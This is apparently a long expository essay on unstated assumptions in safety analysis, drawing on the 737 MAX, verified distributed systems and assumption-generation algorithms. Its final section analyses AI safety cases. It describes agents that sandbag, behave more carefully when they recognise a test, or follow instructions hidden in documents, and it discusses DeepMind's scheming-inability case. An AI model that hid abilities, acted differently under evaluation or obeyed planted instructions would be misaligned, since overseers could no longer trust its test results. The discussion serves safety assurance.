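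Drouin and colleagues warn that pessimistic estimates can also hide the most important contributors to the total risk when analysts combine them with realistic estimates for other hazards. A plant's operator might then spend money on a hazard that only looks large because analysts assessed it crudely.

Analysts cannot bound contributors that nobody has thought of, because no one can say what the worst case would be. Drouin and colleagues leave these to other measures, such as safety margins. The robot's 0.4 m margin protects people against any unforeseen effect that lengthens the stopping distance by less than that. If dust has already used 0.3 m, only 0.1 m remains for unforeseen effects. A margin in the stopping distance does not protect anyone from a robot that stops correctly and then starts again.

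The line between the two groups is not sharp. Drouin and colleagues' examples of known omissions include mechanisms that nobody has recognised, which seem to belong in the other group. The grouping also depends on who has the knowledge. The supplier's engineers know that the fleet software sends commands to stalled robots, but whoever writes the robot's safety case may not. For that person, the commands are an unknown contributor until somebody asks the supplier.

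### The hazard assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares what Boeing assumed about pilots with what the crews did. Boeing had considered the hazard that occurred on both flights, but its analysis left out the fault that caused it, so it also omitted most of what the pilots would see and hear.

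The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. In some conditions, the engines and housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing countered this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, an adjustable horizontal surface at the tail.

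MCAS moved the stabiliser when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps fully retracted and either of two sensors measured an angle of attack above a threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. A single sensor with a false high reading could therefore trigger MCAS repeatedly.

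Boeing's engineers assessed what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it should not. For the normal range of flight conditions, they classified this hazard as "major", which is above "minor" but below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". In Boeing's usage, a major hazard had a remote probability and could reduce control or redundancy or increase the crew's workload. The class determines the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training.

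Four of the assumptions behind this classification concerned pilots:

- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the usual way, without a specific procedure.
- They need no exceptional skill or strength to do so.
- They act immediately to reduce any extra force on the controls, by adjusting the trim or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
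- They follow the procedures that their training has taught them to memorise.

Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models. They were consistent with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Like the assumptions built into machinery standards, they were already part of the method, and nobody had to think them through again for MCAS.

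Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in an engineering simulator. The engineers moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning beside them, feel a heavier control column and notice the nose dropping. Boeing explained that it was testing how the pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause.

The engineers therefore did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. On the real aircraft, other systems use the same sensor, so a false reading can activate the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It can also produce the alerts IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE, which mean that the two sides of the cockpit show different airspeeds and altitudes. None of these effects appeared in the test, and the NTSB did not find them in the stabiliser trim safety assessment either.

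In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds. Pilots evaluated the hazards again in a simulator, and the classification stayed the same.

### What the crews faced

On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. The captain's stick shaker activated as the nose lifted for take-off, and the airspeed and altitude displayed on his side differed from those on the right. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, and later for its speed.

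After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for 10 seconds to lower the nose. The crew trimmed the nose up, and about five seconds later MCAS lowered it again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and MCAS does not act when the flaps are extended. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement but did not fully reverse the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

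A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight and landed safely. They countered several MCAS movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he moved them back to normal, the problem returned almost at once, and he disconnected the trim again. The crew used manual trim for the rest of the flight and reported working through three checklists.

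After the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered a revision of the flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and included an instruction for pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them set. Four months later, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59.2 degrees more than the right sensor's. The stick shaker activated, and the crew received the general Master Caution warning along with the airspeed and altitude alerts.

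The captain only partly reversed the first MCAS movement. He fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data are consistent with the switches having been used. The pilots then had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two short electric trim inputs, which suggests the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS acted again five seconds later and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died.

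The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots.

The flight that landed safely shows that a crew could control the aircraft with this fault. But those pilots identified the problem only after several movements, so their flight gives little support to the assumption of immediate recognition. Three flights are too few to establish how often other crews would have coped, and training and experience also affect how people respond. The simulator test could not establish this either, because it presented an easier problem than the one the crews faced.

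### When pilots count as a safeguard but not as a source of failure

The safety assessment treated the pilots inconsistently, including them within its boundary as a safeguard but largely leaving them out as a possible source of failure. Boeing relied on them to keep an MCAS failure from becoming worse than "major", but neither the assessment nor the tests examined how the alerts from a faulty sensor might lead them to respond late or choose another procedure.

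A boundary that moves in this way makes a system look safer than the analysis shows. In the safety case, analysts count on a person to prevent an accident. If the accident happens anyway, people can attribute it to "pilot error" and leave the safety claim for the design unchanged. An FAA handbook cited by the NTSB says this term has historically covered a pilot's failure to make a correct decision or take proper action. Under that definition, almost any departure from Boeing's four assumptions would count as pilot error.

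The same thing could happen with the warehouse robot. The analyst might add a worker with an emergency stop button as protection against the fleet software. The safety argument then depends on the worker, so the analyst has to ask whether the worker can see the robot, how long they take to react and what else they are doing. If those questions are out of scope, the analyst can't count the worker as protection. STPA, a hazard analysis that models who controls what and with what feedback, includes operators in the model for this reason.

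The NTSB found a similar condition in the FAA's guidance. The guidance allows manufacturers to assume that pilots will respond appropriately, but this depends partly on the manufacturer showing that controls, monitoring and warnings minimise crew errors. A manufacturer cannot show this with an analysis that leaves out the warnings.

### Four seconds to recognise and react

The FAA asked a second group, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how the agency had certified the MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, led the team, whose other 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other civil aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), traces part of the problem to a figure for how quickly pilots respond.

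FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and another three to react. Manufacturers appeared to have turned this instruction for test pilots into a design assumption about all pilots. An erroneous MCAS command moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move 1.08 degrees, which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome. The first movements on the two accident flights lasted 10 and 9 seconds and, at that rate, would have moved the stabiliser about 2.7 and 2.4 degrees.

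The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's times. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A test pilot also knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on an ordinary flight expects none. In a NASA study, active airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. FAA studies of general aviation pilots recorded delays of many seconds and sometimes many minutes, but the NASA result is more relevant to airline crews.

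The guidance also misplaced the burden of proof. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. They could use one second without evidence, no matter how confusing the malfunction was.

Other tests also had boundaries that made the problem easier. To show that pilots could handle an aircraft that was out of trim, Boeing used three seconds of movement at the ordinary electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees. At the MCAS rate, three seconds would have given 0.81 degrees. Members of the review team who tried Boeing's engineering simulator found that its manual trim wheel did not reproduce the forces on the real one. Those forces grow with speed and with the distance from trim. A crew that has cut out the electric trim before bringing the aircraft back into trim has to overcome them by hand.

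### A design that outgrew its analysis

Boeing certified the MAX as a new version of an existing aircraft. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to reassess only the parts it has changed and the areas affected by the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their combined effects, how systems interact, or the people operating them.

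MCAS was difficult to see within that boundary. Many certification documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it did not update the certification plans and some other documents. The review team also found that Boeing had not consistently updated the hazard assessment as the design changed. According to the NTSB, Boeing did re-evaluate the hazard in a simulator, but the test still did not include the sensor fault.

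The team believed that the FAA would probably have required a separate review if its technical staff had known the details of MCAS, which used the stabiliser in a new way, to change how the control column feels to the pilot. The team also thought this review would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the column. One of Boeing's reasons for the "major" classification was that pilots could return the aircraft to level flight with the column alone. The team reached its view after two accidents, but somebody could have tested beforehand whether the stabiliser could overpower the elevator.

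The analysis also took credit for flight conditions. Outside the normal range, an MCAS failure belonged to the more severe "hazardous" class and needed a probability of no more than one in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by one in 1,000, the assumed probability that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions. The failure itself then had to be no rarer than one in 10,000:

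10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The review team considered this a misuse of the one-in-1,000 figure, which it believed was meant for choosing flight tests. The calculation gives the rarity of the flight conditions as much weight as evidence about the system, so that rarity needs its own evidence.

### Recommendations and rule changes since 2019

A week after publishing its report, the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations and asked for a response within 90 days. It wanted Boeing to reconsider every 737 MAX assessment that assumed pilots would act immediately and appropriately, and to consider all the alerts that could accompany the fault. It asked the FAA to seek the same review for other large airliners certified in the United States and to warn foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots and to write them into its rules. The last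 two recommendations called for standards for cockpit tools that show pilots which action to take first, and then a requirement to install such tools.

In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already judged the available methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory. The NTSB thought better methods had probably appeared since then, but manufacturers still did not have to use them.

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors. This change removes the single fault that started both accident sequences. It does not by itself show how pilots respond to several alerts at once, which was the subject of most of the recommendations.

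The general rule, 14 CFR 25.1309, took longer to revise. It underlies most safety assessments of aircraft systems, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to speed up the revision because an advisory group had proposed changes in 2001. In August 2024 the FAA published a final rule that made the criteria for assessing different systems more consistent, and it replaced its guidance from 1988. Consistent criteria help reviewers compare assessments, but they are not the validated method the NTSB requested for testing assumptions about pilots. The Changed Product Rule also lets manufacturers certify some changes to older designs under earlier versions of a regulation, so a new rule applies only partly to those aircraft.

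### Recording what is outside and who answers for it

A manufacturer could object that every analysis needs limits. Boeing could not have simulated every fault that might move the stabiliser, with every combination of alerts, weather and crew. Drouin and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear plants, where a model of every way each component can fail would be too complex to use. Boeing also had a reason to test the stabiliser's movement without regard to its cause, because one test could then represent many faults.

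The objection is right about boundaries in general, but it does not justify this one. A single test can represent many faults only if they look alike to the pilot. The faulty sensor did not meet that condition, because a false reading also affects airspeed, altitude and the stall warning. Boeing's engineers needed to check for this, and a list of the other systems that used the sensor would have shown it without their having to simulate everything.

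SureshKumar and Kannan (2026), in *A Formal Theory on Problem Space as a Semantic World Model*, argue that a system's boundary should commit engineers to an account of what is inside, what is outside and what passes between them, though engineers often treat it as an informal convenience. Their theory lets an engineer choose any part of the modelled world as the system of interest, as long as the engineer keeps the interactions across the new boundary well defined. For the robot, this means that the analysis can leave out the fleet software but must include its restart command, because that command crosses the boundary.

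SureshKumar and Kannan also distinguish interactions that are only possible from those that become active under particular conditions. The restart command is always possible but becomes active only when a robot has stalled, so someone watching the robots drive normally might never see it. They illustrate the theory with an invented conversation between an engineer and a client. The conversation shows how to apply the theory, but not whether engineers who use it miss fewer hazards.

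An exclusion needs a written reason, the name of whoever will deal with what it leaves out, and the conditions under which somebody must reconsider it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review handled one of its own exclusions in much this way. The FAA had asked the team to consider whether the design was suitable for maintenance, but none of its members had the expertise. The team reported that it could reach no conclusion and recommended that the FAA study the adequacy of its policy and assumptions on maintenance training. The question was still open, but the report made clear that the team had not judged the design suitable for maintenance.

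Assigning an excluded matter to someone else helps only if that person receives the information needed to deal with it. Boeing's argument for the "major" classification relied partly on pilot training, and an FAA board was responsible for assessing what training pilots of the MAX would need. During certification, however, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft of the crew's operating manual. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the board was therefore not fully aware of MCAS and could not adequately assess the training it required.

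## Assumptions between components, and how to compute what a proof needs

Boeing's argument for the MAX relied on pilot training, but the board that assessed the training did not know what the argument required of it. Software engineers can write down this kind of dependence as a contract, which states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. For example, the contract for the warehouse robot's drive unit (its controller and brakes) might assume that the sensor reports anyone in the robot's path by the time they are 2 m away, and guarantee that the robot then stops before reaching them.

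### The rule for combining contracts

Contracts let engineers analyse components separately and then join the results. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the simplest rule for doing so. They write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the statement that any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. The rule is:

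If ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

The sign ∥ means that two components run together. "True" stands for an assumption that always holds, so the second statement means that M₂ satisfies A whatever its surroundings do. For the robot, M₁ is the drive unit, M₂ is the sensor and P is the claim that the robot stops in time.

Few real components guarantee anything unconditionally. If the sensor needs a clean lens, it has its own contract. Engineers must then check that the sensor's guarantee implies what the drive unit assumes, and that something else, such as a cleaning schedule, keeps the lens clean. Any condition that no component or procedure ensures remains an assumption of the whole system.

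Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation*, recorded such conditions in a table for a model car with emergency braking. The camera worked best in even light of 800 to 1,000 lumens. The lidar, which measures distance with a laser, has a range of 12 m, so it was reliable in smaller indoor rooms. A claim that depends on both components is therefore supported only in small, evenly lit rooms, but a reader has to combine two rows of the table to see this.

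### Gaps between correct components

Suppose the sensor's supplier guarantees that it detects anyone standing 2 m away, while the drive unit's contract assumes that the sensor detects anyone at that distance. A worker kneels at a low shelf, and the sensor first detects them at 1.5 m. The robot needs 1.6 m to stop, so it hits the worker at about 0.6 m/s. Both components can pass tests against their own contracts, because the fault is the mismatch between what the sensor's supplier guarantees and what the drive unit's contract assumes.

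A hazard can also go unhandled because each supplier expects the other to deal with it. The robot's manufacturer might assume that the fleet software never sends a move command while a person is in the way. The fleet software's supplier might assume that a robot refuses any command it cannot carry out safely. Either behavior would prevent a collision, but neither company guarantees what the other assumes. If both have written their assumptions down, someone can find the gap by comparing the two documents, but otherwise each document looks complete.

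McCamant and Ernst (2004) write in *Formalizing Lightweight Verification of Software Component Composition* that software errors often occur at the interfaces between separately developed components, and that upgrades make the problem especially acute. An upgrade can remove behaviour that the component's supplier never guaranteed but that another component needs.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

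Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a program satisfies a specification. The specification describes the required behaviour and the assumptions about the program's environment, such as its network and disks. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined how well such assumptions held in three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers store copies of the same data and follow a protocol that keeps the copies consistent when messages arrive late or a server crashes.

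The proofs covered the protocol's implementation. A thin layer of mostly unverified code, called the shim layer, connected it to the network and the disk. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, comparing the systems with one another and testing them with faults such as duplicated messages and interrupted disk writes.

| System | Shim layer | Specification | Verification tools | Protocol |
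|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Nine of the 11 shim layer bugs could make a server crash or hang. Two of Chapar's bugs show how a correct proof can fail to protect a system. Chapar's servers used algorithms that assume a reliable network but exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite newer data, and a lost update could block later ones. Chapar's developers replied that the system keeps its data consistent if the communication properties in its formal model hold. They were right about the proof, but the servers' network did not have those properties.

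Verdi's shim layer deleted the old copy of the data on disk before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Another Verdi bug appeared when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. Code that a tool had generated from a verified program exhausted the memory reserved for nested function calls, which crashed the server helping the first one catch up. The proof did not cover that memory, so it depended on the unstated assumption that the memory would not run out.

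IronFleet's specification had a bug involving duplicate requests, a hazard that two parties could each leave the other to handle. Networks can deliver the same request twice, and a server that carries it out twice may, for example, add to a counter twice. IronFleet's server did remove duplicates, but the specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed one operation to bring a counter to any value.

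The developers did not consider this a bug. They knew that the specification omitted the requirement, and said that the application using the library could remove duplicates itself. Fonseca and colleagues argue that applications generally expect the library to do it. Whichever view is right, an application developer who expected the library to remove duplicates would be relying on behaviour that a later version could lose without failing verification. The developers responded by adding a code comment that explains the limit.

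The tools can also introduce unstated assumptions. IronFleet's distribution included incompatible libraries that crashed the prover, the program that checks the proofs. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the output before the crash message, so it accepted every program, including ones that asserted something false.

### What the bug study supports

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, although they searched specifically for them during an effort of more than eight months. In comparison, 12 of the 555 bug reports they sampled from four widely used unverified systems concerned protocols. They warn against comparing the total bug counts, because the unverified systems are larger, have many more features and have had far more users.

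In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that verified systems should be compared with systems that engineers checked by other techniques with the same resources. The study cannot show how the two compare. It also covers only three prototypes, and because it focused on source code, it may have missed bugs in other trusted parts. Its evidence on where assumptions failed is stronger, because the developers had confirmed or fixed nearly all the bugs it found.

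*Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) says the bugs were in the formal specifications and proofs, not in the original descriptions or implementations of the protocols. This is consistent with the absence of protocol bugs, but it is wrong about where most of the bugs were. Eleven of the 16 arose in the code and runtime that connected the verified program to its surroundings, and they affected running servers.

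This location helps testers because the interface components typically have only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these components that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Some of the tests deliberately break the program and check whether verification fails. If a broken program still passes, the specification has probably omitted something. To detect the missing requirement about duplicates, the tool needed an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts with random changes, depending on which function the researchers tested.

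### Data that passes every check

Chapar's servers accepted duplicate messages without checking for them. A gap can also remain when the receiver checks every message correctly. Kim, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, study this problem at trust boundaries, where data passes between parts of a system that have different security policies. Their definition uses Φ(a) for what the receiver's checks establish about an item of data a, and R(a) for what the receiver needs to be true of it. A trust boundary semantic gap exists when the item passes the checks but

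Φ(a) ⊭ R(a)

which means that what the checks establish does not imply what the receiver needs. In contract terms, Φ is the guarantee and R is the assumption.

The definition excludes missing checks, checks with programming errors and checks that omit a rule the designers intended to include. It applies separately to each kind of data at each boundary. "Checks" include format tests, passwords and digital signatures. Signatures are included because a valid one shows which key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the file is safe to run.

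The attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network monitoring software, depended on this difference. Attackers changed the process that turned the company's source code into a finished program. SolarWinds signed the result, and about 18,000 organisations installed the validly signed updates. The customers needed the program to match the intended source code, but the signature did not prove this. In the Log4Shell attack, a text string passed as a valid log entry, but the logging software treated part of it as an instruction and contacted a server the attacker controlled.

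Kim and colleagues analysed 75 incidents from 2014 to 2025 and sorted what the receiver still lacked into four dimensions, several of which can apply to one incident. The table applies these dimensions to a restart command that has the correct format and a valid signature from the fleet software.

| Dimension | What the robot still needs to know | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | That the fleet software, and not an intruder with its key, issued the command | 64 |
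| Spatial | That the command cannot send the robot outside the approved aisles | 62 |
| Temporal | That the path is still clear when the command arrives | 40 |
| Interpretation | That "resume" means the same to the robot as to the fleet software | 59 |

These figures show how varied the gaps are, but not how common among all attacks. The researchers started with 81 incidents that led to real exploitation and excluded six because the exploited boundary had no such check in its design.

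Kim and colleagues propose that designers record what crosses each boundary, what the checks establish and what the receiver needs, then trace each gap back to the boundary where it began. Applied to the SolarWinds attack, the method leads to a control that confirms the finished program matches its source before anyone signs it. The researchers derived this control after the attack, so the example does not show that designers would have thought of the missing property beforehand. The method guides human review and does not work out the receiver's needs automatically.

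### Computing the weakest assumption

If engineers have a precise model of a component, a program can compute what the component needs. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) presents an algorithm for this. Its inputs are a safety property, a list of the actions through which the component interacts with its surroundings, and a model of the component's states and the actions that lead from one state to another.

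The algorithm determines whether the component is safe in all surroundings, in none, or only in some. If only in some, it produces the weakest assumption, which describes exactly those surroundings. The assumption is called "weakest" because it rules out no surroundings in which the component is safe.

Consider a simple model in which the robot stops for a person, reports "stopped", later reports "path clear", and obeys a "move" command at any time. The property is that it never drives with a person in its path. The algorithm has three steps:

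1. Combine the model with the property, and mark every violation of the property as an error state. Hide the actions that the surroundings can neither observe nor control.
2. Work backwards from the errors. If the component can reach an error through hidden actions alone, mark the state it starts from as an error too, because the surroundings cannot prevent what follows. If this marks the initial state, no surroundings are safe.
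3. Forbid every sequence of interface actions that might lead to an error. The sequences that remain make up the assumption.

For the robot, the algorithm derives from the model that the fleet software must not send "move" between "stopped" and "path clear". The safety case's author could have written this from experience, but the algorithm finds it even if nobody has thought of it.

The result depends on which actions the interface includes. If the robot does not report "path clear", the fleet software cannot detect when the person has left. The weakest assumption is then that the software never sends "move" to a robot that has reported a stop. Păsăreanu and colleagues state more generally that an interface with fewer actions gives an assumption that is at least as restrictive, and that sometimes no assumption is enough. If the resulting assumption is unacceptably strict, the robot's designers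 would have a reason to add the "path clear" message.

### A Mars rover and a taxiing aircraft

Giannakopoulou and colleagues tried their algorithm on control software for K9, an experimental NASA Mars rover. They asked what the rest of the software had to do so that two parts of the program would not interfere through a shared variable. They expected to find that every access needs a lock, which allows only one part to use the variable at a time. The computed assumption was weaker because it did not restrict behaviour that could never occur, such as reading a value that no part of the program could have written while the lock was held.

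In the second test, a developer suspected that the program violated another property but could not produce an example. The algorithm reduced a model with 524 states to an assumption with seven. The assumption required the main control component to take a lock before reading a variable and to hold the lock until it had cleared the variable. The component's design complied, which gave the developers more confidence in it. In the worst case, however, the algorithm's work grows exponentially with the number of states. Its results also need interpretation. For instance, an assumption that another component must hold a lock forever suggests a fault in the component under analysis.

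Păsăreanu and colleagues later adapted the algorithm to a system with a part that is very hard to model. TaxiNet is a neural network that uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway and its angle to that line. A controller steers the aircraft using these estimates. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

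The researchers left out the camera and network and modelled only the controller and the aircraft's movement. They first confirmed that this part is safe if every estimate is correct. They then allowed the estimates to take any value and computed which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. Some wrong estimates were harmless because the controller responds to them as it does to the correct one. In the largest version, the network had 303 possible outputs and the model had 92,709 states. The resulting assumption had 301 states and took about 82 seconds to compute.

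It must still be shown that the network satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues considered a formal proof infeasible, so they used the network's results on 11,108 images to estimate how often it would violate the assumption. For both versions of the network they tested, the probability of at least one violation approached 1 as the run became longer. A violation need not take the aircraft off the taxiway, however. The assumption in this test used only the network's estimates, since the aircraft may not know its true position in operation, and leaving out the true position makes the assumption stricter.

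### How far conditions can deviate

The robot's stopping equation also gives the weakest assumption that lets it stop for a person standing 2 m away, which is that it brakes at 4 ÷ (2 × 1.4) ≈ 1.43 m/s² or more. The safety case assumes 2 m/s², so braking could be about 29% weaker than assumed before the robot would reach the person.

Zhang, Garlan and Kang address the related problem of finding the largest set of environmental deviations that a design tolerates. One method takes a model of the design, a safety property and a description of the expected environment. It computes the weakest assumption and removes everything the designers already expected, which leaves the unexpected behaviour that the design can still handle. If the designers expect braking of 2 m/s² or more, the tolerated deviations are rates from 1.43 up to 2 m/s².

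The set is more informative when two quantities can deviate together. If t is the reaction time in seconds and b is the braking rate in m/s², the robot's total stopping distance is 2t + 2/b. Keeping it within 2 m requires

t + 1/b ≤ 1

With braking at 2 m/s², the reaction time could rise from 0.3 s to 0.5 s. With a reaction time of 0.3 s, braking could fall to 1.43 m/s². If both happened at once, the robot would need 2.4 m to stop and would hit the person. A safety case that lists the two margins separately could mislead a reader into thinking both are available at once.

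### Which premises a proof used

Another computation starts from a finished proof. It takes a model made up of separate premises, together with a property that a program has proved from them, and finds a smaller set of premises that is still enough to prove the property. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, call this set an inductive validity core. A core is minimal if removing any single premise makes the proof fail.

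The simplest way to find a minimal set of premises is to remove premises one at a time and repeat the proof, which is slow for a large model. Ghassabani and colleagues instead use existing solvers, which are programs that check whether a group of logical statements can all be true. A solver proves a property by showing that the premises contradict the property's denial. It can then report an unsatisfiable core, a smaller group of these statements that already contradict one another. The researchers' algorithm applies this to proofs by induction, which show that a property holds at the start and that every step preserves it. The algorithm tries to produce a minimal core, and they reported promising results for its speed and the size of the cores.

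Suppose a model of the robot includes its speed, reaction time, braking rate and detection distance, and assumes that people stand still and that the battery is at least 20% charged. The core would contain all of these premises except the one about the battery. It would therefore show that the proof depends on people standing still, which the safety case never mentions. The absence of the battery premise from the core is also worth investigating, because the charge may be irrelevant or the model may have left out an effect of low voltage on the brakes.

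Cores can also expose a proof that succeeds for the wrong reason. For example, an engineer might enter three premises: braking is always at least 2 m/s², braking on a wet floor is 1 m/s², and the floor is wet. Because these premises contradict one another, a solver can prove anything from them, even that the robot stops within a centimetre. A core containing only these premises, and nothing about speed or distance, would show the engineer that something is wrong. Ghassabani and colleagues list overconstrained premises and overly weak properties among the problems that cores help to diagnose.

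A premise outside the core may still be useful. If a robot has two sensors and either is enough to prove the claim, a minimal core contains only one of them, and another core might contain the other. An engineer who removed the second sensor because the first core omits it would lose the protection it provides when the first sensor fails.

### What the model cannot express

These methods can find an unstated assumption only if the model can express it. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance (2026)*, a paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, argues more generally that a formal proof establishes a property relative to a model and its assumptions. Showing that the specification is adequate and that the model matches the real environment takes separate evidence. Giannakopoulou and colleagues, for example, translated the rover's design documents into a model by hand, and an error in that translation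 could have produced a correct answer about the wrong program.

Verdi's proof did not model the memory for nested function calls, so even a precise list of the premises it used could not have included a limit on that memory. To discover the crash, somebody had to add that memory to the model or test the program with a server that was far behind.

In the robot's case, the braking calculation has no variable for how fast a person walks. If an engineer adds one and sets it to 1.5 m/s towards the robot, the distances that the robot and the person cover before the robot stops must together be no more than 2 m:

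0.6 + 2/b + 1.5 × (0.3 + 2/b) ≤ 2

The robot now needs to brake at about 5.3 m/s² or more, so braking at 2 m/s², which seemed to leave a margin, falls far short. Both calculations are correct for their own models, but neither includes a restart command, so neither can produce the assumption about the fleet software. That assumption comes from the model of states and commands, which contains no stopping distances and therefore cannot show that the brakes are too weak.

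## What safety arguments for AI models assume about testing and deployment

Computing which premises a proof needs requires a model in which the premises are explicit, and nobody has such a model for a large AI system. Developers train the system on data and specify little of its behaviour directly. A safety argument therefore depends mainly on tests and on the assumptions that connect test results to a claim about the system in use.

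Suppose the supplier of the warehouse's fleet software adds an AI agent (an AI model that acts through software tools) to decide when to restart stalled robots. In 10,000 simulated stalls, the agent never orders a robot to move while a person is in the way. The supplier wants to claim that the agent won't do so in a real warehouse either, and this claim depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could be false for the restart agent |
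|---|---|
| The tests drew out the model's full ability | The agent seemed unable to override a robot's safety stop, but it could do so with more time or better instructions |
| The model behaves in use as it did under test | The agent recognises the simulator and takes more care there |
| The tested version and tools are the deployed ones | After the tests, the supplier gives the agent access to maintenance commands |
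| The test environment was isolated | A command from a test reaches a real robot |
| The attacker stays within the threat model | The tests covered intruders on the network, but somebody hides an instruction in a delivery note |

Safety claims depend on the five assumptions to different degrees. A claim that the agent cannot do something requires tests that drew out its full ability, because an agent can also fail for lack of time, tools or effort. A claim that the agent could do something but won't do it depends more on the agent behaving the same way in deployment as in testing.

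### An inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people examined the case, each working about one day a week for three months.

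In a simplified form, the argument is:

H ⇒ (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

Therefore ¬H

H stands for severe harm through scheming, S for stealth (the ability to evade oversight) at the level of the most skilled humans, and A for situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings). The symbols ¬ and ∨ mean "not" and "or". The conclusion follows from the two premises, so any weakness must be in the support for the premises.

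The second premise comes from tests on proxy tasks, which stand in for what a scheming model would have to do in reality. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, examined whether one of Google's customers could rely on the case, and they list defeaters (specific reasons why a claim may fail) that remain open. Three of these affect the step from testing to use:

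- The tests of situational awareness had no protection against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.
- A model with situational awareness might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, so it could hide the awareness that the test was meant to detect.
- Tools, memory and other software around the model might add stealth that the model lacked when DeepMind tested it.

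The human scores used for comparison were noisy, and the comparison gave the opposite result on two of five tasks. Barrett and colleagues report that the earlier review found the proxy tasks only weakly supported the claim that the model lacks these abilities in real use.

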